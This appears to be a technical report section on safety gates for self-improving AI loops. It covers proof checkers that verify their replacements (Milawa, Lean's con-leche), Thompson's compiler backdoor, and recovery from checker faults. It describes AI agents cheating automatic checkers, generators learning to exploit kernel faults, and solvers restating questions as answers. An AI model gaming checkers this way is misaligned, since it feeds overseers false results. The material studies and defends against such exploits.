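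### Testing the assumptions behind the contrast

The theorem about rules that accept or reject a set of parameters doesn't apply to this gate, although the gate is such a rule. The theorem's overlap assumption fails when the gate uses all the parameters, because the controllers close to the verified one are all safe. The important difference is therefore the information a gate uses. A classifier that uses only a few summary features can't identify that safe region. One that used every parameter could in principle accept exactly the same controllers as this gate, but without a proof nobody would know that they were all safe.

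The proof-based gate also has to take very small steps to stay safe. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested 18 classifiers on the controller, and all failed to meet the two conditions. Most had a roughly constant error rate, which automatically violates bounded risk, so their failures add little to the theorem. The proof-based gate accepted all 500 changes without an error, but these random changes were about 30 times smaller than those given to the classifiers. At the classifiers' step size, it would have accepted fewer than one change in a million.

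Because the steps are so small, optimizing the controller as far as possible within the verified region improved its performance by only 3%. To go further, Scrivens verified the improved controller and drew a new region around it. Ten rounds of this raised performance by 10%, but the distance to the nearest obstacle fell from 0.357 to 0.050, which left less and less room for changes. For a robot arm in open space, the safety margin grew instead. With obstacles added, a typical run stopped improving after the sixth round, although the gate could still accept tiny safe changes. A system can therefore meet the condition called unending progress without improving, because the condition depends on the number of accepted changes, not on how much they help.

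In one of five runs with obstacles, the gate accepted six unsafe controllers out of 400 because L was an estimate, not a proven bound. A proof-based gate is also limited by its definition of safety. In a test on a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, safety meant passing a set of adversarial prompts, and L was again an estimate. The model passed all 42 of its safety tests during training when the set had 10 prompts, but with 50 prompts it failed 20 of 49 tests and ended the run unsafe by that standard.

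Scrivens also assumes that the evidence about each change stays limited. A gate that can run more tests can separate good changes from bad ones more sharply over time. Wu and colleagues use this for changes meant to raise a fixed score. They allow an error rate of α = 0.05/(k(k + 1)) on the k-th attempt, which adds up to at most 5% over any number of attempts. To accept an improvement of size μ with a probability of at least 1 − β, it is enough for the number of paired tests n to satisfy

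n > (2/μ²)(√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

For an improvement of five percentage points and a 90% chance of accepting it, this gives about 9,500 tests on the first attempt, 25,000 on the thousandth and 40,000 on the millionth. Because the number of tests grows this slowly, a statistical gate can keep its total risk at 5% and still accept most improvements of that size. Halving μ quadruples the number of tests.

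This guarantee requires that no candidate can change the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much of the 5% remains. A change to the evaluator needs a separate justification, because the old evaluator's scores don't show whether the new one is trustworthy. The method therefore suits changes to a generator much better than changes to a checker. Scrivens's theorem doesn't directly cover changes to a checker's source code either, because it assumes parameters that vary continuously.

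### What the theorems leave possible

These mostly worst-case results show that every fully general gate fails on some candidate, but not how often a real generator would produce such a candidate. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* likewise concludes that the formal limits restrict self-improvement without ruling it out. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) distinguishes checking one fixed version of a system from certifying in advance that a guarantee will survive later changes. Nothing in the theory prevents people from verifying a particular version, then verifying the next one when it arrives.

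Practical systems also change much less than the theorems allow. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) notes that automated machine learning typically modifies some parts of a system within a fixed framework. The paper focuses on a different risk, that a system that keeps changing itself may stop generalizing from its training data to new cases.

Moser and colleagues' impossibility theorem also allows gates that are sound but not complete. A gate that rejects every change is sound but useless. A better gate accepts a change only with a proof of improvement that a fixed, sound checker approves. Such a gate always finishes and never accepts a false improvement, but it misses infinitely many real ones. Under Moser and colleagues' simple score, a proof of improvement has to show that the current program never outputs 1. Some programs run forever but cannot be proved to do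 so. Replacing one of these with a program that outputs 1 would be a real improvement that the gate could not accept.

A system that rejects a good change to its checker usually loses only time, because the old kernel still works. Suppose it approves a new checker only if every theorem that checker accepts is provable under the old rules. Then, as long as the old rules are sound, it will never approve a checker that accepts false theorems. This requirement allows faster programs and shorter forms of proof, but not stronger axioms that prove new theorems, so people would have to decide whether to trust those axioms.

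## Proof checkers whose replacements were proved correct

In 2009, Jared Davis finished Milawa, a theorem prover that replaced its own checker ten times. Before each replacement, Milawa had to prove that the new checker would accept only statements the original could prove. In October 2026, Lean gained a kernel that Claude had written and proved consistent. People decided what to change in both cases, so neither is a loop improving its own checker. But both show how much a proof can establish about a new checker and what people still have to trust without proof.

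### Milawa's chain of checkers

Milawa starts with a Level 1 checker that accepts only proofs written in the most basic steps of logic. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes it as 800 lines of code inside a kernel of 1,700 lines. The code is short enough for people to review, but proofs in such small steps become enormous.

Each later level accepts more kinds of step. Suppose a proof has established "(P or Q) or R" and needs "P or (Q or R)". This takes eight steps at Level 1 and one at Level 2. Level 2 adds 26 shortcuts like this, and higher levels add stronger ones, such as splitting a problem into cases. Level 11 is a full theorem prover, because one step can run a whole series of tactics.

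Milawa's documentation calls the first checkers A, B and C. A verifies that B accepts only formulas that A could prove, B helps verify the same about C, and so on. The finished prover at the end of the chain finds all these proofs and writes each one in a form the checker below can read. Nobody has to trust the prover at this stage, because the lower checker rejects any faulty proof.

To justify a shortcut, Davis wrote a function that expands it into basic steps. For example, going from "P or Q" to "Q or P" takes two basic rules. One gives "not P or P" for any P. The other combines "P or Q" with "not P or R" to give "Q or R", which is "Q or P" when R is P. Milawa then proves that the function always produces a valid Level 1 proof with the right conclusion. After that, Level 2 can take the shortcut without running the function, because the longer proof is certain to exist.

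The table gives the cost of proving one moderately difficult theorem at different levels. Size is in millions of data cells.

| Level | Size of proof | Time to build | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ran out of memory | | |
| 2 | 8,289 | 1 h 44 min | 8 h 44 min |
| 4 | 1,117 | 38 min | 47 min |
| 7 | 222 | 13 min | 31 min |
| 9 | 129 | 3 min | 7 min |
| 11 | 27 | 8 s | 3 min |

These gains built on one another. The proof that Level 11 is trustworthy was too large to write at Level 1 or Level 2, so Milawa needed the checkers in between. Every theorem that Level 11 accepts still has a Level 1 proof, though that proof may be too large for any computer to store.

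### The command that swaps the checker

Milawa's kernel has a command called `switch`, which replaces the current checker with one the user has defined. The kernel refuses unless it has already accepted a proof of a particular statement, the fidelity claim:

For every x that the new checker accepts, there is a proof p with the same conclusion that the Level 1 checker accepts.

Each level's fidelity claim is about Level 1, even when a higher level checks its proof. Suppose Level 2 accepts a proof of Level 3's fidelity claim. Since Level 2 is faithful to Level 1, the claim must also have a Level 1 proof. If Level 1 proves only true statements, the claim is true, so Level 3 is also faithful to Level 1. The same argument works at every later level.

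The fidelity claim is only about which proofs exist, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a proof of it. People still have to decide for themselves to trust Level 1.

The proof describes the new checker as a mathematical function, but the kernel runs it as a program. If the two differed, the proof would not apply to the program that runs. Milawa therefore uses the same definition for both. When a user defines a function in the logic, the kernel passes that definition to the underlying Lisp system. The kernel also prevents users from redefining its own functions.

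Risk also accumulates differently in a chain of proofs than in a chain of statistical tests. Ten independent statistical approvals, each with a 1% chance of error, would leave about a 10% chance that at least one was wrong. In Milawa, all ten approvals are right if the original kernel is sound and runs correctly, so the risk doesn't grow with each approval. A fault in that kernel would put all ten in doubt.

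### From the kernel to machine code

Everything in Milawa therefore depends on the original kernel. In 2009 the argument for trusting the kernel was informal, so people had to read its code and the description of its logic. Magnus Myreen and Davis later replaced this argument with a proof in HOL4, a separate theorem prover. HOL4 can prove that Milawa's logic is sound because its own logic is stronger. Milawa could not prove this itself, by Gödel's theorem.

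The HOL4 proof also shows that the kernel's source code follows that logic and that the computer runs the code correctly. Proving that the code runs correctly is the hard part, because an ordinary Lisp system has 15 to 50 megabytes of source code, so Myreen and Davis built a small Lisp system, Jitawa, and verified its 8,200 machine instructions. Jitawa took five days to run through Milawa's whole chain, about eight times as long as a standard Lisp system.

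According to the final theorem, Milawa either stops with an error or reports only theorems that are true in its logic, whatever input it receives. Myreen and Davis's proof covers the `switch` command and shows that the kernel's check of the fidelity claim preserves soundness through any swap, not just the ten that Davis made. An untrusted program could therefore propose new checkers without weakening this guarantee, which makes the kernel's check a useful model for a feedback loop.

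The proof also turned up two small mistakes in the kernel. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, a shorter paper that preceded the 2015 one, Myreen and Davis say they see no way to derive a false theorem from either. One mistake let the kernel accept definitions with badly formed lists of inputs, which could probably have caused unpredictable behavior on an ordinary Lisp system.

The theorem does not cover HOL4, its description of the processor, or a small unverified program that sets up memory and handles input and output, so people still have to trust these. No proof can rule out a hardware failure either.

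### A Lean kernel that Claude wrote

Lean's developers wanted verified checkers because people found kernel faults in 2026. Breitner first tried a different approach, asking Claude on July 30 to modify nanoda, the independent kernel written in Rust, so that it would justify every step with a small proof in set theory. Such a checker doesn't need a proof that it always works, because it provides evidence each time it runs. After a few weeks the modified kernel could handle a sizable part of mathlib, but the extra proofs and checks made it too slow to be practical, and Breitner abandoned it.

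The attempt did produce a useful tool, which rebuilds Lean's complicated data types from five basic ones and proves that the rebuilt versions follow the right rules. The kernel fault behind the false Collatz disproof was in the code for the complicated types.

Con-leche, the kernel that followed, has one proof that covers every run. According to de Moura, Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's heavy supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. Lean was shipping con-leche by mid-October, less than three months after Breitner began the first attempt.

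Con-leche doesn't have to justify each step, because its correctness proof covers every run in advance. It checks all of mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

"Consistent" here means that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. The model interprets each Lean type as a set and each object of that type as a member of the set. Lean treats statements as types and proofs as their objects, so a statement with a proof corresponds to a set with at least one member. A contradiction corresponds to the empty set, so con-leche can never accept a proof of one.

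The proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent, which Lean's own rules can't prove. Gödel's theorem makes an assumption of this kind necessary. Models of Lean's logic use the usual axioms of set theory plus others that provide extremely large infinite sets.

A new Milawa checker can accept only what Level 1 could prove. Con-leche's theorem instead compares the checker with set theory, so Con-leche could in principle accept a theorem that the official kernel rejects, provided that the theorem holds in the model. This comparison tests Lean's rules as well as the code, because if the rules allowed a contradiction, a kernel that followed them correctly could not have such a model.

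### The Rust version and the Riemann hypothesis

A proof about con-leche's source code doesn't cover the compiler or the runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has its own compiler and runtime. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm.

The second kernel guards against compiler and runtime faults, but it protects much less against a mistake in con-leche's consistency proof, because con-ron's guarantee relies on that proof.

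Both kernels soon had a difficult test. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, first tried the versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean. Neither could check the proof because they didn't support one of the data types it used. A newer version of con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads, while nanoda took nearly 28 minutes on 80. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, lists con-ron among the checkers that had verified the proof.

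Con-leche can safely decline a proof, and its theorem doesn't promise that it will accept every correct one. But its consistency proof must be updated whenever the kernel is extended or Lean's rules change. Arthur Adjedj is simplifying the logic that the official kernel implements, and Breitner makes the same changes in con-leche and repairs its proof to make sure they introduce no inconsistencies.

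### Verifying a close copy of the official kernel

Con-leche's proof doesn't establish that the official kernel is correct, because the two are different programs. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, a Lean kernel written in Lean, comes closer. Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean* describes it as derived directly from the official kernel, which is written in C++. Carneiro reported in *Lean4Lean* that it ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel and could check all of mathlib.

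Because lean4lean follows the official kernel closely, a proof about it is better evidence about the official design. For the same reason, it shared the fault behind the false Collatz disproof. When people found that fault, lean4lean's unfinished consistency proof did not yet cover the kind of definition involved. De Moura argues that extending the proof to those definitions would have exposed the fault.

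In October, de Moura expected the verification to be complete within a few months. On December 3, Breitner mentioned rumors that AI had finished the underlying theory, but nobody had published it. Lean4lean already works as an ordinary checker. It accepted all 175,187 modules of the Riemann proof, although Sutherland had to raise its default step limit for five of them.

### When the old checker has a fault

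Faults in the official Lean kernel were the reason for writing a replacement, con-leche, but the official kernel also checked con-leche's consistency proof. If the official kernel can accept a proof of a contradiction, it can also accept a proof that an inconsistent replacement is consistent.

The strength of the old kernel's approval as evidence then depends on how likely the proof is to use the kernel's fault. In an invented example, 10% of proposed checkers are unsound, and proposers find genuine proofs for half of the sound ones. If one in 10,000 unsound checkers is approved because its proof uses the fault by accident, about one approved checker in 45,000 is unsound. If a generator has instead learned to use the fault and gets half of the unsound checkers approved, one approved checker in ten is unsound. This is the same proportion as before the check, so approval provides no information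 about whether a checker is sound.

Con-leche is closer to the accidental case, because the known faults in the kernel required unusual constructions and Breitner supervised the work closely. A loop that rewarded its generator for getting new checkers approved could be much closer to the other case.

Asking the new checker to verify its own proof doesn't solve the problem. *A self-verifying theorem prover* compares this to asking someone "Do you ever lie?" A rejection would reveal that something was wrong, but an unsound checker might well accept the proof. An independent checker provides better evidence because it would wrongly accept the proof only if it also had a fault that the proof could exploit. Davis also ran Milawa's chain of proofs on several computers and Lisp systems, so that a fault in any one of them would be less likely to go unnoticed.

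Faults can also persist because a loop selects for them. Suppose a loop scores candidate checkers by how many of its stored proofs they accept. If some of those proofs rely on a fault, a checker without the fault will reject them and score lower. The loop would then favor replacements that preserve the fault, even though nobody designed it to.

### Thompson's attack and Wheeler's test

The computer scientist Ken Thompson described a deliberate version of this problem in a 1984 lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust." People often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they have to compile each new version with the old one.

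Thompson's attack starts with a compiler that has two hidden additions. One inserts a backdoor when the compiler compiles the program that checks passwords, and the other inserts both additions when it compiles a compiler. The attacker can then delete the additions from the source code. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, but the next compiler built from it will still contain the attack.

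A proof checker could pass on a fault in the same way. A corrupted Lean compiler could insert a fault into con-leche without changing its source code, and the consistency proof would still be correct because it describes the source. Milawa's machine-code theorem removes much of this risk because it describes the instructions that the processor runs, with no compiler in between. The small unverified setup program still goes through a compiler, and HOL4 depends on the software and hardware it runs on.

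David A. Wheeler's answer for compilers, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from a different source. Suppose compiler A is under suspicion and its source code looks clean:

1. Compile A's source code with the second compiler. The result should behave like A, although its machine code will look different.
2. Use that result to compile A's source code again.
3. Compare the new program with the suspect copy of A, bit by bit.

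If A always produces the same output from the same input, the two programs should match exactly unless A contains a hidden addition. The second compiler can be slow and have other faults, as long as it doesn't contain an attack that affects A in the same way. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler applied the test to GCC, a widely used compiler, and used it to expose a Lisp compiler that Wolfgang Goerigk had deliberately corrupted in earlier research.

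Con-leche and con-ron use the same idea of independent construction, but people compare their verdicts rather than their machine code. Matching verdicts on one proof don't show how the two programs would treat others, so an attack could stay hidden until a particular proof triggered it. Someone who wants to know whether one theorem is proved cares about agreement on that proof. A loop meant to use the new checker on millions of future proofs needs broader evidence, or must keep running both kernels.

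### Who chose the changes

Davis planned Milawa's entire proof with ACL2, an existing theorem prover, before Milawa repeated it. Davis also chose what each level should add, after studying which steps made the proofs so long. Breitner decided what kind of checker Claude should build and when to abandon the first design. Neither project rewarded a generator for finding new checkers that passed, so neither tests how reliable the proofs are against a system trained to get its proposals approved.

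A loop could automate more of the work. Con-leche shows that AI can write a fast kernel and help prove it consistent, whereas lean4lean's verification has taken years. But Lean has no equivalent of Milawa's `switch` command, which automatically accepts or rejects a new kernel. If the same AI wrote the checker and the theorem about it, the AI could make the theorem too weak to guarantee anything useful, and the old kernel would still correctly accept the proof. Milawa avoids this by fixing the form of the fidelity claim in the kernel. In Lean, people have to read the theorem and judge whether it is the right one.

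A gate would also need a separate test of usefulness because, as Davis and Myreen point out, a checker that rejects every proof would pass Milawa's test. Even the levels that Davis chose didn't always help. Checking the example theorem took 52 minutes at Level 5, compared with 47 at Level 4. A loop that had relied only on the con-leche bundled with Lean in November would have accepted no false theorem, but it would have rejected the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

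## Re-checking stored results and controlling updates

Repairing a checker protects only later results. The store still holds everything the old version accepted, and the generator may have trained on it. A loop therefore needs procedures for re-checking and cleaning its store, and rules for when a changed model may replace the current one.

### What each check can catch

The pseudonymous author Sonny shows in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* why one check isn't enough. Sonny built seven tiny Lean files, all of which compiled. One is legitimate, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one proves that 1 is prime.

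| Trick | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Adds "2 + 2 = 5" as an axiom | List of axioms |
| Uses `sorry` in place of a proof | List of axioms |
| Switches off the kernel for one step | Replay |
| Uses a number system with only one number, where 2 + 2 and 5 are equal | Reading the statement |
| Changes the meaning of the plus sign | Reading the definitions |
| Defines "prime" without requiring the number to be at least 2 | Reading the definition |

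The list of axioms shows any assumption beyond the three standard ones that ordinary proofs use. Replay passes the stored proofs through the kernel again, using a tool called leanchecker. The file that switched off the kernel listed no extra axioms, so only replay exposed it. The last three files contain valid proofs of statements that mean something unexpected, and every kernel accepts them.

According to The Lean Language Reference, replay also catches bugs in how Lean keeps track of theorems while it checks several at once. But leanchecker assumes that the compiled files it reads are well formed, and an attacker could write one that isn't.

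### Comparing a proof with a trusted statement

Comparator guards against malicious files too. A person first writes a trusted file that contains the theorem statements without proofs. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool then takes these steps:

1. It compiles the trusted file in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can change, and exports the result as plain data.
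2. It does the same with the submitted file.
3. It compares the two versions of each statement, including every definition the statement uses.
4. It confirms that the submitted proofs use only permitted axioms.
5. It passes the submitted theorems and definitions to one or more kernels.

The sandbox is necessary because compiling a Lean file can run any program the file contains. Nobody should compile the submission beforehand, since doing so could alter the trusted file. Exporting matters because Lean loads compiled files straight into memory, where a malicious one could interfere with the checker.

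If the trusted file uses the ordinary definitions, comparator rejects all three of Sonny's misleading statements. A person then only has to read the trusted file and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a 13-million-line proof in which people wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem.

Comparator is less reliable when a problem requires an answer as well as a proof. Suppose the trusted file leaves a blank for the answer and requires a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when the answer is true. The intended answer is "true" or "false," but a solver can fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this, so Reservoir recommends a separate check of every such answer. A loop that trained on problems of the form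 "find all functions such that..." would need that check, or its generator could learn to restate the question as its answer.

All this takes time, and some developers prefer a faster check. Axiom Math's *verify proof* describes a tool that trusts the Lean environment so that it can handle more proofs. The company acknowledges that metaprogramming can fool the tool, and directs users with untrusted code to slower, isolated alternatives. A loop can use the fast check during search and the strict one before storing anything. If 5% of attempts pass the fast check and the strict check takes five times as long, strict checking adds only 25% to the checking time. The feedback during search would still come from the fast check, so the training reward should depend on the strict one.

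### Running several kernels

Since October 2026, Lean has included a `lake check` command that exports a whole project and replays it through the official kernel in a sandbox. It doesn't compare the statements with a trusted copy. With the `--paranoid` option, it also runs nanoda, lean4lean and the two verified kernels, con-leche and con-ron. De Moura also describes a version of the official kernel that stops when its memory becomes corrupted instead of silently giving a wrong answer.

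The Lean Kernel Arena is a public comparison of 36 checkers. It tests each checker on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones, and estimates the processor time needed to check mathlib. None of the five kernels in the table accepted an invalid proof.

| Kernel | Processor time for mathlib | Memory | Valid tests not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 33.7 min | 9.9 GB | 0 |
| lean4lean | 40.3 min | 9.9 GB | 7 |
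| con-leche | 17.0 min | 4.9 GB | 6 |
| nanoda | 16.0 min | 5.9 GB | 2 |
| con-ron | 9.6 min | 4.2 GB | 6 |

Running all five checkers takes about 3.5 times as long as running the official kernel alone. Requiring them all to accept would also exclude some correct proofs. Lean4lean wrongly rejected seven valid tests, while the other three alternatives gave no verdict on the valid tests they failed to accept. When the checkers disagree, a loop can keep the result out of the store until someone investigates.

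Agreement between kernels is weaker evidence when they share mistakes. Nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, and six of those nine, written in five programming languages, accepted the same one. Widely used kernels can also share mistakes. Lean's release notes describe a fault that affected both the official kernel and nanoda. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so no program may extract data from a proof. Otherwise, someone could store 0 in one proof and 1 in another proof of the same statement, extract both numbers, and conclude that 0 = 1. When the official kernel failed to determine whether something was a proof, it treated it as a non-proof and allowed the extraction.

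Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof, although it had caught all the faults that Selsam found in the summer. A loop that relied on those two kernels would therefore have stored the proof. Lean4lean is believed not to have the fault, so adding it as a third kernel would probably have helped.

### The problem of scale

Re-checking gets harder as projects grow. De Moura puts mathlib at 2.5 million lines, Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at 13 million, and a proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem at over 50 million. People are already proposing libraries of more than a billion lines. De Moura says the current way of running external kernels can't handle projects of this size.

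A very large proof can still be checked once. Anthropic used comparator and nanoda to re-check its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. Several external kernels also checked the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But an ordinary reader may not have the necessary hardware. Buzzard, writing for the Xena Project, reported that he ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof, and that he succeeded after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

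Mathlib gives a rough idea of how much computing time and storage re-checking takes. *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline* (Ullrich, 2026) reports compiling mathlib's more than 9,000 files in nine and a half minutes with about 23 cores busy, or 3.6 core-hours. If time and file size grew in proportion to length, 50 million lines would need about 73 core-hours to compile and 11 hours of processor time to replay in the official kernel. The exported file would grow from 5.9 gigabytes to about 118, and to over two terabytes for a billion lines. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because AI-written proofs may be much harder or easier to check than mathlib.

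An organization that trains large models can spend 73 core-hours on a check, but not every time it adds a lemma to its store. The tools need to be able to check only what is new, and de Moura says Lean's developers are working on incremental checking and a more compact export format. Leanchecker can already check selected files and assume that the rest are correct, which saves a great deal of time. But if someone finds a fault in the kernel, every earlier approval comes into question and the organization must replay the whole store again.

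### Recovering from a checker fault

When people find a fault in the checker, a loop can recover in this order:

1. Stop adding results to the store.
2. Repair the checker, and keep an example of the fault as a permanent test.
3. Replay the entire store with the repaired checker and at least one independent one.
4. Remove the results that fail, along with everything that depends on them.
5. Identify and correct the models that trained on the removed results.

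After the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, Lean's developers quickly repaired the kernel and added the exploit to the Lean Kernel Arena's tests, so that anyone can check whether another kernel has the same fault. De Moura says they also began tracking nanoda's updates daily, because an outdated second kernel had let the disproof through. The official kernel in Lean 4.35.0, which contains the summer's repairs, accepts all of mathlib when the library is replayed in the Arena's tests, and so do con-leche and nanoda.

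A full replay automatically finds results that depend on a rejected lemma. The kernel reads the store in order and adds a theorem to its list of known facts only after accepting the proof. If it rejects a lemma, every later proof that cites the lemma fails, because the lemma isn't on the list. Checking each file separately, assuming the others are correct, would miss these failures.

The dependent results may be worth keeping in quarantine. Suppose the repaired kernel rejects the proof of a lemma that 40 other proofs cite directly and another 260 rely on indirectly. If the lemma is true and the prover finds a valid proof of it, all 300 become usable again unchanged, provided nothing else they rely on failed. If the lemma is false, each of the 300 theorems needs a different proof, and some may be false.

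A valid proof can fail when it is replayed. Before version 4.33.0, Lean's kernel could stop checking a deeply nested proof at a point that depended on the computer, so a valid proof might pass on one machine and fail on another. The Lean Language Reference describes a change that replaces this varying cutoff with a fixed, adjustable limit. A loop should therefore distinguish proofs that the kernel rejects from those it doesn't finish checking, and recheck the latter with a higher limit.

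Updating the library at the same time as the kernel can also change the definitions that the proofs use. The mathematician Floris van Doorn points out that definitions in mathlib change, although reviewers usually prevent changes to their mathematical meaning. Every project therefore records the exact version of mathlib it uses. Replaying the exported proofs with their original definitions keeps the effects of a kernel repair separate from those of a library update.

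Replay also can't find new material when a faulty result influenced it but isn't cited in it. For example, STP writes new conjectures based on theorems it has already proved, and OProver trains on pairs of failed and revised proofs. To remove such material, the loop has to record where each item came from. *Falsifiable Release Gates*, a study of a self-improving agent system discussed below, applies this approach to an agent's memory, so that deleting a fact also deletes every record derived from it. The study tested this rule in all 273 states of a small model of the memory and confirmed that the test detects a version that leaves derived records behind.

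### Why weights are harder to clean

Deleting a lemma from a library leaves the unrelated parts unchanged, but in a trained model, each example's effect depends on the changes that earlier examples made.

A model with only one weight shows why subtracting a training example's original contribution may not remove its effect. Suppose the weight starts at 1, training on example A adds 2, and training on example B then squares the result. The weight goes from 1 to 3 to 9. Subtracting A's original contribution from the final weight gives 7, but without A the weight would have stayed at 1. The only way to get the right answer here is to start over and train on B alone. A large language model has billions of weights and far more training steps.

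If each round continues training the previous round's model, the developers can return to the last copy saved before the first bad result entered training. For example, if the first bad result appeared in round 12, they would return to the model from round 11. They can then train that model on the valid results from later rounds, which remain in the cleaned store.

Recovery is simpler if every round trains a fresh copy of the starting model, as in Polu and colleagues' experiments. Developers could remove the bad proofs from the accepted pool and repeat one round of training to get a model that was never trained on them. This approach requires more training each round, but developers don't need a record of which round first went wrong.

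Developers could also continue training the current model on corrected examples, as in Moya and colleagues' experiment with audits. This uses fewer resources, but improvement on the audited examples doesn't prove that the old behavior is gone.

After a prover's kernel has been repaired, how urgent it is to return to an earlier model depends on how much computing time the current model still wastes trying to exploit the old bug. With a test suite, returning to an earlier model is safer, because fixing one gap in the tests may leave another that the model can exploit in the same way.

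### When a new model replaces the old one

Developers can return to an earlier model only if they saved it. They also need to save the versions of the store, the checker and the training program that produced it. If they restore a model without cleaning the store, the next round of training could reintroduce the same bad behavior.

To catch bad updates, a promotion gate tests the new model and the current one on problems that neither has trained on, and replaces the current model only if the new one does better. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go, used a simple gate. Each new version of its network played 400 games against the best version so far, and had to win more than 55% of them to replace it in generating training games.

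The 55% threshold reduced the influence of luck. A new network that was only as strong as the old one would win 200 of the 400 games on average, and more than 220 only about 2% of the time. But a new network that would win 52% of games in the long run would pass only about one time in ten. Training continued from the latest network whether or not it passed, so rejecting a better network only meant that the program generated games with a slightly weaker one for longer.

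AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, had no such gate. It updated a single network continually and always generated games with the latest version. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports that AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero in 60 of 100 games of Go. This shows that AlphaZero could do without the gate, but not that removing it helped, because the two programs also differed in other ways. Later games can expose and correct a bad update because the rules of Go always determine the winner correctly. If a checker accepts wrong results, later rounds may reinforce a bad update instead.

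A gate also becomes less useful as a loop reuses its test problems, because candidates can be selected because of lucky scores, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's search. New test problems reduce this effect but cost money to produce. Occasional longer tests that include an old version can catch slow drift that tests with a fixed time limit miss.

### A gate the improver could not edit

Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, describes a gate for a system that proposes changes to itself. The gate follows five rules:

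- It accepts a change only if accuracy strictly improves and the change passes adversarial tests.
- The part of the system that proposes changes can't edit the acceptance criteria.
- People can reverse any accepted change in one step.
- A change can't be accepted on the strength of old test problems alone.
- Scores come from externally verified answers, not from the model's own confidence.

In a July 2026 trial, a small language model's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20% to 70% after the system adopted a strategy it had proposed itself. The gate rejected one candidate that only made the model more confident and another that lowered its accuracy. On tasks that a capable model could already solve, the system adopted nothing.

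Soni also tested all 72 possible inputs to a simplified model of the gate and found that the five rules held for each. For every rule, a deliberately broken version of the gate failed the test, so the test can detect such errors. These results are strong evidence about the gate's logic, but they don't show whether the accuracy tests are good enough, because the simplified model leaves out everything the system learns.

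The rise to 70% comes from one run, and Soni designed the system, the gate and the tests. Soni acknowledges both limits and plans to invite outside attacks. The trial doesn't show how the gate would perform against a generator that had learned over thousands of rounds what the gate accepts. Soni's reported time of 0.021 milliseconds per request covers safety checks and choosing a model when the system answers a user, but not the much larger job of testing each proposed change.

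An earlier part of the system can make its safety policy stricter by itself, but a person has to approve any change that makes it looser. The same rule would suit a checker, since a false acceptance usually does more harm in a loop than a false rejection. But under this rule, the checker will reject more and more good results unless the system also tests each change on results already known to be correct.

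### Repairing checkers as models get stronger

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October 2026), Zeng, Zhong and colleagues measured how much that testing matters. They used weaker AI models to find and repair gaps in automatic checkers, then had stronger models try to cheat the repaired versions. In a separate audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, AI agents had found ways to cheat on 22%.

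The table gives the percentage of successful attempts by one of the stronger models, Claude Opus 5, before and after the repairs.

| Benchmark | Cheating without seeing the checker | Cheating with the checker's code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (command-line tasks) | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| KernelBench (fast GPU programs) | 93.1% → 0.0% | 98.1% → 81.1% | 98.7% → 98.1% |
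| SETA (generated command-line tasks) | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% | 95.3% → 90.3% |

The repairs stopped most cheating by agents that couldn't read the checker's code, and usually reduced honest success only slightly. The largest drop was on SETA, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. But an agent that could read the checker's code still cheated successfully in most attempts. A generator that trains against a checker for many rounds may come to resemble such an agent.

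Testing each repair on legitimate solutions prevented much larger losses. Without this validation, Opus 5's honest success rate on Terminal Bench fell to 71.2%. Its rate of cheating with the code also fell slightly, to 57.5%, so skipping validation improved security a little but rejected about a fifth of honest work.

Further rounds of repair reduced cheating, but by less each time. On Terminal Bench, the rate of cheating with the code was still 96.1% after the checker was moved out of the agent's reach. Two rounds of repair reduced it to 76.8%, five to 72.9%, ten to 67.0% and fifteen to 63.1%. Chong Zeng and colleagues didn't train a model against the repaired checkers, so the study can't show whether repairs would keep pace with a generator that was learning at the same time.

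### The European Union's rule on feedback loops

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers some systems that keep learning while in use. Developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations," which the Act calls feedback loops. They must also take appropriate measures against any loops that remain.

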